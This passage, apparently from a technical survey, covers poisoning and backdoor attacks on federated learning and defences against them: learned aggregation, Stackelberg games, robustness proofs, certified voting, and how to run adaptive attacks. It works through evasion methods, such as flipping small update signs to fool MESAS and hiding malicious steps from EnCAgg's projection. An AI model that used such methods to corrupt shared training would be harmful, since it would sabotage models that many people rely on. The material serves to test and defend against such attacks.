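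Their attack tried to control COUNT during training, but an attacker could also edit the finished update. Suppose a model has a million parameters, of which 530,000 increased in the malicious model and about 505,000 in the honest ones. The attacker turns the 25,000 smallest increases into decreases of the same size. COUNT now matches the honest models, while the Euclidean distance, MAX and MIN stay the same because they ignore signs. If the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, the edit moves the update by only about 1% of its length, which should barely affect the cosine distance, VAR or the backdoor. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and the attacker would have to edit every layer. Even so, a test of MESAS should include this edit.

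MESAS can also remove many honest clients. In a test with a clean-label backdoor, it cut the attack success rate from 39% to 4% but discarded about nine of the 11 honest clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko explain that when nearly half the clients are malicious, one unusual honest client can leave the other honest clients without a majority. They tried and failed to cause this deliberately. An untargeted attacker would have good reason to keep trying, so testers should record how many honest clients MESAS removes. Testers should also set the significance thresholds before the test, because the best values depended on how the data were divided.

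### Learning how to weight clients

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, use reinforcement learning on the server's side. Their defence, AdaAggRL, assumes that an honest client trains on the same data throughout, so images reconstructed from its updates should look similar from round to round. The server uses gradient inversion to produce 16 rough images per client, turns them into lists of features with a pretrained network, and measures the distance $d$ between two sets of features. It converts this distance into a similarity,

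$$S = 2\cos\!\big(\tanh(d/2)\big)-1,$$

which is 1 for identical sets and falls towards 0.08 as they move apart.

The state consists of four similarities for every client in the round:

- between the client's actual update and the one its reconstructed images would produce
- between its current images and its earlier ones
- between its current images and the average over all clients in the round
- between its earlier images and that average

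The action is a set of four weights that add up to 1, plus a threshold $b$ between 0 and 1. Each client's score is the weighted sum of its similarities, and the server ignores any client that scores below $b$ times the highest score. With weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, a client with similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.86, and one with 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.51. If $b=0.7$ and 0.86 is the highest score, the cutoff is 0.60 and the server ignores the second client. The server also rescales the scores, which this example leaves out. Each rejection adds one to the client's penalty count $h$, each acceptance subtracts one, and the server divides the client's weight by $\lambda^h$. With $\lambda=2$, if a client returns to good behaviour after three rejections in a row, its first acceptance lowers $h$ to 2, so it starts with a quarter of its normal weight.

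The reward is the fall in the global model's loss during the round,

$$r_t = f(w_t)-f(w_{t+1}).$$

In a simulated federation, the server learns which weights and threshold give the largest total reward over many rounds. It can therefore learn to rely less on the comparison with the average when clients hold very different data.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaAggRL with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The server drew ten clients in each of 500 rounds. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, under the learned attack of Li, Sun and Zheng.

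| Rule | MNIST, similar clients | MNIST, different clients | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.50 | 15.63 | 9.00 |
| Norm clipping | 57.50 | 49.00 | 8.50 |
| Krum | 68.75 | 15.63 | 9.00 |
| FLTrust | 73.00 | 43.75 | 64.50 |
| AdaAggRL | 96.55 | 95.59 | 75.31 |

The median's result is weak evidence about the learned attack, because a crude attack that boosts malicious updates did even more damage, cutting the median's accuracy on MNIST with similar clients to 9.8%. A likely reason is that at least half of the ten clients were malicious in about 13 of the 500 rounds, and the median offers no protection in such rounds. FLTrust's result is more informative, because FLTrust kept 92% to 96% accuracy against three older attacks on the same data but fell to 73% against the learned one.

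The scores also seem to come from test sets of different sizes. Nearly all the older rules' scores under the learned attack are exact multiples of 1/200 or 1/32, which suggests they were measured on 200 or even 32 images. With 200 images, FLTrust's 73% has a margin of error of about six points. AdaAggRL's lead is much larger than that, but the ranking of the older rules is unreliable.

An attacker who knows AdaAggRL would try to look consistent. A client that trains on the same mislabelled images every round already looks somewhat consistent, and Wang and colleagues found that the boosting attack could also make malicious clients look stable. Comparing clients with the average over all clients helped to expose them, but malicious clients contribute to that average. The defence withstood two older attacks with up to 90% malicious clients, but it can't withstand every attack at that level.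 If 90% of clients trained consistently on the same false labels, they would look both stable and typical. Wang and colleagues suggest future work on an attack that maximises damage while keeping the reconstructed data stable.

### Choosing rules and tracking trust

*FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) describes a defence that chooses between plain averaging, the median and Krum in every round. The defence measures how much the updates' lengths vary, how well their directions agree and how long their average is. It uses these measurements to estimate each rule's reward, adds a bonus for rules it has seldom tried under similar conditions, and picks the rule with the highest total. The reward is the change in accuracy on a small validation set minus $\lambda$ times the amount of computation the rule requires. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with five malicious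 clients out of 20.

| Clients and attack | Averaging | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different, lengthened updates | 20.2 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| Different, updates of normal length | 39.4 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 38.8 |
| Similar, lengthened updates | 43.3 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 44.3 |

FedStrategist beat the best fixed rule only once, by just over a point, but was never more than a point behind it. This makes it useful to an operator who doesn't know which conditions to expect. A weak attack would explain averaging's high score in the second test more simply than Haque and colleagues' argument that the score hides a compromised model. The attack was untargeted, so accuracy is the measure of damage.

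During that attack, FedStrategist chose averaging in 92% to 94% of rounds at every value of $\lambda$. Haque and colleagues write that raising $\lambda$ makes FedStrategist more cautious, but their formula implies the opposite, because a higher $\lambda$ penalises the median and Krum more than averaging.

An attacker could exploit how the defence learns by having malicious clients behave honestly when they expect averaging and attack when they expect another rule. Averaging would then earn the best rewards, so the server would come to rely on it. Once it did, the clients could send updates that damage the model while keeping all three measures within their usual range. Haque and colleagues tested an attack that disguised the length of its updates, but left attacks on several measures at once to future work.

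*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) trains a neural network to raise, lower or hold each client's trust score, which sets the weight of the client's updates. The network's inputs are the direction and length of each update, the update's effect on validation accuracy, and a running estimate of whether the client is malicious. Its reward rises when it penalises malicious clients and falls as the attack success rate rises. This reward can be computed in a simulation, but the operator of a live system doesn't know which clients are malicious or what the trigger is. Palit presents the defence as suited to secure aggregation, although measuring an update's direction, length and effect on accuracy requires access to individual updates.

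In tests with five of ten clients taking part in each round, a fixed backdoor reached a 41% success rate. The defence scored 0.53 at telling malicious clients from honest ones, where guessing scores 0.5. In another set of runs, the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% in the first round to 43% in the fiftieth. An attacker has little need to adapt when a fixed attack does this well. The three alternative controllers in Palit's comparison produced models with only 16% accuracy, so the comparison does not show whether the network does better than plain averaging.

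*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who poison some rounds and behave honestly in others. The server knows that at least two particular clients are honest. It reduces every update to two numbers, the update's positions along the two directions in which that round's updates vary most, and groups nearby points. The distances between the known honest clients' points determine what counts as nearby. A small neural network then adds artificial points around the edge of the honest group so that honest clients with unusual data can join it. Finally, the server averages the real updates in the group.

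Their attackers don't know the aggregation rule. An attacker who did could hide in the directions that the server ignores. Suppose a share $\delta$ of clients all add the same step of length $\gamma$ to the honest average, at right angles to the two main directions, where honest updates barely differ. The step creates a variance of $\delta(1-\delta)\gamma^2$ in its own direction. If $s$ is the standard deviation of all the updates along the second main direction, the server keeps ignoring the attack as long as

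$$\gamma < \frac{s}{\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}.$$

With 20% malicious clients, the step can be almost $2.5s$ long. In the server's two-number summary, the malicious updates match the honest average, so the server will probably accept them. If it also accepts the honest updates, the aggregate moves by up to $0.5s$ per round, and the attacker can use the same direction every round.

### Committing before the attacker moves

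In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the best response. In robust aggregation, the server is the leader. If $D(\theta,\phi)$ is the damage when the server uses policy $\theta$ and the attacker uses $\phi$, the server should choose

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ D(\theta,\phi).$$

The maximum covers every response available to the attacker, including attacks that nobody has tried yet.

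*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) applies this idea when the server doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces. The attacker may be running an untargeted attack, a backdoor, a learned attack or several at once. In simplified form, the server draws an attack type $\xi$ from a chosen distribution $Q$, simulates a strong attack of that type, and looks for a starting policy that performs well after a short period of adaptation:

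$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\big[D(\theta_\xi,\phi_\xi)\big].$$

Here $\theta_\xi$ is the policy adapted to type $\xi$, and $\phi_\xi$ is that type's response. The server does most of the learning in simulation and adapts the policy further during real training.

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) proves that the learning method reaches a first-order $\varepsilon$-meta-equilibrium in $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ steps, with $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ samples per step. "First-order" means that the guarantee concerns gradients. At such a point, small adjustments to the policies bring little improvement, but a very different attack could still do much more damage. If the number of steps and samples grows as these bounds do, halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many steps and 16 times as many samples per step, or 64 times as many samples in total.

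The guarantee covers only the attack types in $Q$. If $Q$ contains corner-patch backdoors but no backdoors based on rare inputs, failing completely against the rare-input backdoors does not lower a policy's average. *Meta Stackelberg Game* reports strong experimental results against attacks of uncertain and unknown types, so the policy may generalise, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Adaptation during training can help with a new attack only if the attack affects something the server measures. A backdoor with an unknown trigger may leave validation accuracy unchanged, so the server may have nothing to adapt to.

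### When a random choice helps

The leader can also commit to a probability for each rule and draw one at random each round. Suppose a server can use Krum or the trimmed mean, and the attacker can use an attack built for either. The invented figures below give the damage per round, which adds up over time.

| | Attack built for Krum | Attack built for the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 20 | 2 |
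| Trimmed mean | 8 | 14 |

A server that always uses Krum suffers 20, and one that always uses the trimmed mean suffers 14. If the server uses Krum with probability $p$, the two attacks cause expected damage of

$$20p+8(1-p)=8+12p \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2p+14(1-p)=14-12p.$$

The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $p=1/4$. The server then suffers 11 under either attack, even if the attacker knows the probabilities.

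The server should draw the rule after the updates arrive, so that the attacker can't know the result before sending one. An attacker who knew the rule would use the right attack every time and cause damage of $\tfrac14\times20+\tfrac34\times14=15.5$, more than if the server always used the trimmed mean. The server should also draw again every round, because an attacker who watches the global model could work out a rule that stayed the same.

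Randomising helps most when an attack that works well against one rule works badly against the other. The attacker can respond by optimising the average damage over many simulated draws, which may produce an attack that works moderately well against both. Suppose such an attack causes damage of 13 under Krum and 12 under the trimmed mean, and so 12.25 on average against the mixture above. The server's best mixture now uses Krum about 15% of the time, which reduces the average damage to about 12.15. This is still better than 14, but the benefit of randomising has fallen from 3 to less than 2. The benefit disappears if a single update does as much damage under each rule as the attack built for that rule.

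Attackers can also rely on their updates adding up over many rounds. If an attacker always pushes in the same direction and the server accepts the update in three quarters of rounds, 100 attempts still move the model 75 steps on average. Choosing randomly between aggregation rules is dangerous if one bad round can ruin the model. If the server uses plain averaging in 1% of rounds, and an attacker sends a huge update every round, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is included in the average within 500 rounds.

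### Alternating attack and defence

The designers of MESAS, AdaAggRL and FedStrategist devised the adaptive attacks on them described above. Palit used a fixed backdoor, and the attackers in *EnCAgg* could vary their behaviour but did not know the rule. The meta-Stackelberg defence was trained against attacks its designers simulated. None of these tests is an independent adaptive attack, so anyone planning to rely on one of these defences should look for such an attack or run one.

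The tester should freeze the defence's learning method, which includes its measures, possible actions, reward, training algorithm, training budget and retraining schedule. The defence's state, such as learned weights, thresholds and client histories, should keep changing as it would in deployment, because freezing it would turn the defence into a fixed rule. If the designers add a new measure after seeing an attack, they have built a different defence, and the test has to start again.

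The test then proceeds in turns:

1. Train the defence on the attacks its designers chose.
2. Train an attacker against it, letting the defence learn during each run, and measure the damage.
3. Retrain the defence by its own method on the new attack and all earlier ones.
4. Train another attacker against the new version, once from scratch and once starting from the previous attack, and keep the more damaging result.
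5. Repeat the last two steps, saving every version of both sides.

The measured damage depends on whether the server or the attacker moved last. In the two-by-two example, a server that starts with Krum suffers damage of 20 once the attacker responds. The server switches to the trimmed mean, which reduces the damage to 8. The attacker then switches attacks and raises it to 14, and the server returns to Krum and lowers it to 2. This cycle repeats forever. Someone who measures only after the server's turns will record 8 and 2 and miss the 20 and 14 that follow the attacker's turns.

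The evaluation of AdaAggRL gave the defence the last turn. The attacker first trained against older rules, and the defence trained on that attack. The attacker then refined the attack against the defence, and the defence trained once more before its accuracy was measured. The 96.55% accuracy therefore shows how well the defence handles an attack it has trained on. Giving the attacker another turn would show whether that accuracy lasts.

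Four turns for each side give four defences and four attackers. Running every defence against every attacker with five random seeds takes 80 runs, in addition to the training. The tester can call the contest settled if the damage after the attacker's turn varies no more over several turns than it does between seeds. If old attacks start working again on new versions of the defence, the contest is cycling, and the tester should report the worst damage in the cycle. The saved results also extend the two-by-two table to four by four. The tester can use this larger table to calculate the best random mixture of the saved defences, then train a new attacker against that mixture. If the damage is still rising when the computing budget runs out, the last figure is only a lower limit on the damage a more persistent attacker could do.

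## What proofs settle and what they leave to testing

However many rounds of attack and defence a tester runs, the next attacker might do more damage. A proof can set an upper limit on the damage from every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the limit may be too high to be useful, and it applies only while the proof's assumptions hold.

### One inequality for every attack

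*Fixing by Mixing* defines robustness with a single number, $\kappa$. Suppose $n$ clients send updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $f$ of them are malicious. The server doesn't know which ones, so the definition covers every possibility. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2\ \le\ \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2,$$

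where $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the updates in $S$. One of these sets contains exactly the honest updates. For that set, the left side is the server's squared error and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The malicious updates can be anything at all. For comparison, a server that could pick one honest client at random would have an average squared error equal to the variance, which corresponds to $\kappa=1$.

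No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose 80 clients send 0 and 20 send 1. If the 20 are malicious, the honest variance is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But the server would receive the same numbers if the malicious clients were instead 20 of those that sent 0, so the rule must return 0 in that case too. The honest values are then 60 zeros and 20 ones, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so the squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance.

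The table shows the lowest possible $\kappa$ for 100 clients and the values that *Fixing by Mixing* proves for three rules, including its own version of Krum. The last column is for Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing, which is explained below.

| Malicious clients | Lowest possible | Trimmed mean | Krum | Median | Krum after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
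| 20 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 18 |
| 40 | 2 | 36 | 18 | 36 | 101 |

The proven values are upper limits on error, so the rules may do better. Even with only five malicious clients, the limit guaranteed for Krum is higher than the average error from picking an honest client at random. With 40, the same is true of the limit for the best possible rule.

### Averaging before aggregating

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the averages. In the five-client example, honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, and the malicious client sends 0.79, a value tailored to Krum. Krum alone returns 0.8. After mixing, four of the five values become 0.87 and the fifth becomes 1.0, so Krum returns 0.87, which is closer to the honest average of 1.0, but the attacker still has some influence.

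If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, mixing gives it a new coefficient of at most

$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

Mixing improves Krum's guarantee when a small share of clients is malicious. With 5 malicious clients in 100, it lowers the proven limit on error from 6.3 to 3.1. With 20, the limit rises from 8 to 18, although mixing may still reduce the actual error.

Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing method also averages updates first, but in small random groups. *Fixing by Mixing* compares the two methods on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, and a very uneven Dirichlet split of the data ($\alpha=0.1$). The table gives each method's lowest test accuracy (%) over five attacks. Accuracy without an attack was 98%.

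| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

These are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so the finished models may be less accurate. A likely reason for bucketing's weaker results is that it averages updates in random groups. Groups of two would turn 17 updates into nine averages, and four malicious clients could corrupt four of them, raising the malicious share from 24% to 44%.

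The trimmed mean shows that the proven coefficients are a poor guide to which method works better. In this setting, mixing raises the trimmed mean's proven $\kappa$ from 3.9 to 12, yet its worst accuracy rose from 27% to 79%. Mixing requires the distance between every pair of updates, so a server that receives only their sum cannot use it.

### From one round to a finished model

The inequality describes a single round. To extend it to training, *Fixing by Mixing* assumes that the variance of the honest clients' gradients never exceeds some value $G^2$, whatever the current model. After $T$ rounds of gradient descent with a robust rule, the server then has a model whose honest loss $\ell$ satisfies

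$$\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert^2\ \le\ 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(\ell_0-\ell^*)}{T},$$

where $\ell_0$ is the starting loss, $\ell^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $L$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves. Longer training shrinks the second term but not the first. No algorithm can guarantee a remaining error below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$.

This theorem requires every client to use all its data in each round. Clients normally use random samples, which add noise that can hide small, persistent shifts. The proof for random samples therefore has each client send its momentum, a running average of its gradients, as centred clipping does. The noise then adds an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The permanent term becomes $36\kappa G^2$, and it doesn't shrink because averaging a client's gradients doesn't remove the differences between its data and other clients'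 data.

The proof also fixes how much memory the clients need. With learning rate $\gamma$, the weight on the previous momentum must be

$$\beta=\sqrt{1-24\gamma L}.$$

The MNIST experiments used $\beta=0.9$ and a starting learning rate of 0.75, which fit this formula only if $L$ is about 0.01. $L$ is usually much larger for neural networks, so the theorem probably does not cover these experiments. Neither theorem covers FedAvg, but the inequality for a single round still applies there because it holds for any vectors.

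Malicious clients can also slow training. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a fixed total number of clients, the number of rounds needed to overcome sampling noise grows in proportion to $1+f$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients. With 20 malicious clients, that part of training takes about 21 times as long as with none.

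### How heterogeneity lowers the tolerable share

For some simple tasks, no fixed $G$ exists. Suppose one honest client's gradient equals the model parameter $\theta$ and another's is always 0. Their variance is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ does. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the variance grow with the average honest gradient:

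$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla \ell_i-\nabla \ell\rVert^2\ \le\ G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients and $\ell_i$ is the loss of client $i$. In the example, the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so $G=0$ and $B=1$.

They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The familiar limit of one half applies only when $B=0$. With $B=1$ the limit is a third, and with $B=2$ it is a sixth. Below the limit, the guaranteed loss above the optimum must still be at least

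$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2,$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. This grows rapidly as the malicious share approaches the limit.

The proof divides the clients into three groups. One group of $f$ clients pulls the model strongly towards one point, a second group of $f$ pulls just as strongly towards another, and the rest pull weakly towards the second point. Either of the first two groups could be malicious, and the remaining clients pull too weakly to compensate for trusting the wrong one.

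Allouah and colleagues also trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding examples of a single digit. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with each of four robust rules and had the malicious clients flip the signs of their gradients. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. This is consistent with a limit below one half, but a test with one attack cannot show that no other algorithm would have worked.

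The convergence proof for a robust rule requires $\kappa B^2<1$. For the trimmed mean with 20 malicious clients in 100, this means $B^2$ must be below 0.375, while the impossibility result begins only at $B^2=3$. Between these values, neither proof shows whether the trimmed mean works.

These limits assume that the server has only the clients' updates. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the usual limit on the share of malicious clients by giving the server a small vetted dataset, as FLTrust does, and pulling the clients' updates towards the server's own. The server can then identify which of two plausible groups is honest, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the vetted data.

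### How attacks "break" rules with proofs

An attack can ruin a model without contradicting a proof about the server's rule, often because the error it causes is within the limit the proof allows. With 20 malicious clients in 100 and normally distributed honest values, the strongest attack on the trimmed mean moves each parameter by 0.42 standard deviations. The squared error is 0.18 times the variance of the honest values, a fifteenth of the proven limit. Baruch and colleagues roughly halved a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy with only slightly larger shifts.

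Inner-product manipulation can also stay within the proven limit, but it can't make the result point backwards while the error is shorter than the honest gradient. With $\kappa=2.7$ and an honest variance of 1, this holds as long as the gradient is longer than about 1.6. The convergence theorem guarantees progress only while the gradient is longer than about 3.3.

Convergence proofs do not rule out backdoors. They concern the honest clients' loss, which barely changes when a backdoor targets inputs that these clients seldom hold. Training can therefore converge as the theorem guarantees and still produce a model that classifies every plane from one airline as a truck.

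Other attacks succeed because an assumption has failed. The simplest case is a round with more than $f$ malicious clients. In the keyboard test, the server draws 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds. If 1% of the population is malicious, a round contains 0.5 malicious clients on average. But a server that sets $f=4$ has about a 20% chance of at least one round with five or more, and one such round allows a huge value to survive trimming. To lower that chance to under 2%, the server has to set $f=5$, which means planning for 10% of the clients in each round to be malicious when only 1% of the population is.

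Xie and colleagues give two reasons why the PoisonedFL attack could defeat aggregation rules with proven guarantees. The assumptions behind the guarantees often don't hold, and a limited change in a model's parameters can still cause a large change in its error rate.

### Certificates for individual predictions

Certified defences avoid the second problem by making a guarantee about the predicted label. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups, trains a separate global model for each group and labels each input by a vote among the models. In the deterministic version, a hash of each client's user ID assigns it to one group, so a malicious client can change at most one vote.

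Suppose 500 models vote on an image, with 380 for "7" and 60 for "1", the runner-up. Each malicious client can move at most one vote from "7" to "1", which reduces the lead of 320 by two. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay "7" with up to 159 malicious clients, whatever they send. This also applies to an image that carries a trigger, as long as models trained without malicious clients would vote this way on it.

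With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and 500 groups, FLCert had a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST, meaning that 81% of the test images get the correct label under every possible attack by 100 clients. One drawback is that each model learns from only about two clients, or roughly 120 images. Another is that the operator has to train and store 500 models and run them all for each prediction.

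Larger groups give better models but tolerate fewer attackers. A second version of FLCert draws the members of each group at random, and its certificates hold with a chosen high probability. If 10% of clients are malicious, a group of six has a 53% chance of containing none of them, and a group of seven has only a 48% chance. Groups can therefore have at most six members if most groups must be free of malicious clients.

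The certificate depends on the number of malicious clients, so it suits small federations better than fleets of phones. If a consortium of 20 institutions forms five groups of four, two malicious members cannot overturn a unanimous vote, and one cannot overturn a four-to-one vote. If 0.01% of a billion phones are malicious, that is 100,000 clients, and the deterministic version would need more than 200,000 models to withstand them. Xie and colleagues also object that the certified accuracy of such defences falls to zero at moderate numbers of malicious clients, which an attacker can reach by registering fake ones.

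CRFL, another certified defence, uses parameter smoothing. The server limits the size of the global model's parameters and adds random noise to them during training, then classifies each input by a vote among many noisy copies of the finished model. If an attack moves the model a distance $D$ and the noise has standard deviation $s$ in every parameter, a label that had a share $p$ of the votes keeps at least

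$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac Ds\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A label with 90% of the votes keeps at least 61% if $D=s$, but could fall to 24% if $D=2s$. More noise makes the vote harder to change but the model less accurate.

A certificate also requires a limit on how far the attack can move the model. According to Cao and colleagues, CRFL considers a particular backdoor attack, in which all malicious clients send enlarged updates in the same round, and limits its effect on the model by limiting how much those clients change their training data. They object that a single malicious client can change its data without limit. They are promoting a rival defence, but the objection matters for any operator who can't limit changes to clients' data.

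### When attackers can only change labels

Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a proof against clients that can send anything is still warranted when attackers only poison data, provided they can choose that data freely. If the task is to estimate an average, for example, a data point $x$ produces the gradient $\theta-x$, so an attacker who can choose any $x$ can produce any gradient. For a broad class of losses, the researchers prove that the trimmed mean with momentum achieves the best possible order of remaining error, whether attackers poison data or send arbitrary updates.

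The proofs also show that the damage depends on how the poisoned data is spread across clients. When data varies more between clients than within each client, poisoning all the data of 10% of clients does more damage than poisoning 10% of every client's data. A tester should therefore include attacks that concentrate the poisoned data in a subset of clients.

Changing only the labels is a much weaker attack. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, an example with features $a$ contributes $(p_k-y_k)\,a$ to the gradient for class $k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A false label changes two of the $y_k$ by 1, so it changes the gradient by a vector of length $\sqrt2\,\lVert a\rVert$. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of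 limit to prove that plain averaging can beat robust rules.

Suppose no poisoned gradient lies further than $A$ from the honest average, and a share $\delta$ of clients is poisoned. Averaging then moves the result by at most $\delta A$. A robust rule's error depends instead on $\xi$, the largest distance of any honest gradient from the honest average. For $\delta$ up to a third, no robust rule can guarantee an error below

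$$\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,\xi.$$

Averaging therefore has the better guarantee whenever $A<\xi/(1-2\delta)$. With 10% poisoned clients, this means $A<1.25\,\xi$. Peng and colleagues find that $A$ and $\xi$ are about equal when clients hold very different data. Then a false label is no more unusual than an honest client's data, and a robust rule loses more by discarding honest clients than it gains by discarding poisoned ones. When clients are similar, $\xi$ is small and robust rules have the better guarantee.

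The experiments used ten clients, one with flipped labels. When clients held similar data, softmax regression was clearly less accurate with averaging than with the robust rules. When each client held a single class, averaging did best, both with softmax regression and with neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean failed with the neural networks. In this extreme split, no honest client has correctly labelled examples of the poisoned client's class, so even a perfect filter could reach only about 90% accuracy.

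*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks without a server, in which each participant combines its model with those of its neighbours. If a participant's only neighbour is poisoned, half of the models it combines are poisoned, even if just 10% of the whole network is. Robust rules can fail there, while the limit on a weighted average's error doesn't depend on how the network is connected.

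The ranking reverses because the threat model limits $A$. If even one client can choose its update freely, $A$ has no limit and the guarantee for averaging no longer holds.

### Applying a proof to the consortium test

If a proof is valid, the tester does not need to search for an attack that pushes a rule's squared error above $\kappa$ times the honest variance, or one that changes a certified prediction with no more than the certified number of clients. The tester still has to check that the code follows the rule in the proof. In a simulation, the tester knows which clients are honest and can divide the squared error by the honest variance in every round. A ratio above $\kappa$ means that the code is wrong or that the round contained more malicious clients than the proof allows.

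Estimating $G$ and $B$ shows whether the convergence theorem is useful. Suppose the 20 institutions in the consortium test send full gradients, and the honest ones have a variance of 6 when the squared length of their average gradient is 4. Late in training the variance is 2 and the average gradient is close to zero. These measurements fit $G^2=2$ and $B^2=1$. The version of the theorem that includes $B$ limits the average squared gradient after long training to

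$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

| Malicious institutions | $\kappa$ for the trimmed mean | Limit on the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 2.7 | None, because $\kappa B^2>1$ |

The squared gradient started at 4, so the theorem guarantees progress only against one malicious institution. With two, the theorem's limit is above 4, and with four it gives no limit. The trimmed mean may still work in both cases, but only testing it against attacks can provide evidence of that.

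These estimates of $G$ and $B$ may also be too low, because the assumption must hold for every model that training could reach, including those it would reach only under attack. The tester should therefore repeat the measurements during the strongest attacks. Allouah and colleagues found a similar gap in a regression task where they could calculate the constants exactly. Their limit followed the measured error fairly well when few clients were malicious, but exceeded the untrained model's loss when more than a quarter were.

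Even a low limit on the gradient doesn't show how many predictions will be wrong, so the tester still has to measure accuracy under attack and run separate backdoor tests. FLCert's certified accuracy covers every attack by the stated number of clients. The tester then only has to measure accuracy without an attack and check that nobody can register enough fake clients to exceed that number.

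## Checking the attack and wording the claim

When a model keeps its accuracy under attack, either the defence is strong or the attack was weak, and accuracy alone can't show which. Researchers studying adversarial examples ran into this problem before those studying federated learning. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker doesn't interfere with training, but a tester still has to judge a defence by attacks that may have been weak.

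### Lessons from adversarial examples

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. They defeated six completely and one partly. All seven made it hard to compute how to change an image to fool the model, but such images still existed. One of the seven resized and padded every image at random. Its designers had called an attack covering more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

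In 2017 almost no researchers tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences and defeated them all. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and used only well-known techniques. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated. Researchers have since re-tested defences for language models in a similar way.

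These re-tests produced a set of checks for spotting a faulty attack. For example, an attack with no limit on how much it may change the image should always succeed, and one that has more information about the defence should do at least as well as one that has less. The evaluation of a defence called thermometer encoding, combined with training on adversarial examples, failed the second check. The designers' attack had full access to the model and left accuracy at 80%, while images prepared on a different model lowered it to 67%. The attack with full access was therefore faulty, and Athalye and colleagues built one that lowered accuracy to 30%.

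Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected such signs into a checklist that can reveal a weak attack. They warn that a useless defence could pass every item, so passing doesn't prove that the attack was strong.

### Checks for a federated test

The first run should have no defence. The server averages the updates, the attacker may send updates of any length, and an untargeted attack should reduce a ten-class model to about 10% accuracy. If it doesn't, the code probably has an error, such as a reversed sign that makes the attack help training.

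Some attacks, such as the backdoor version of ALIE, do little harm under plain averaging even when they work correctly, so they need to be tested against an aggregation rule they are known to break.

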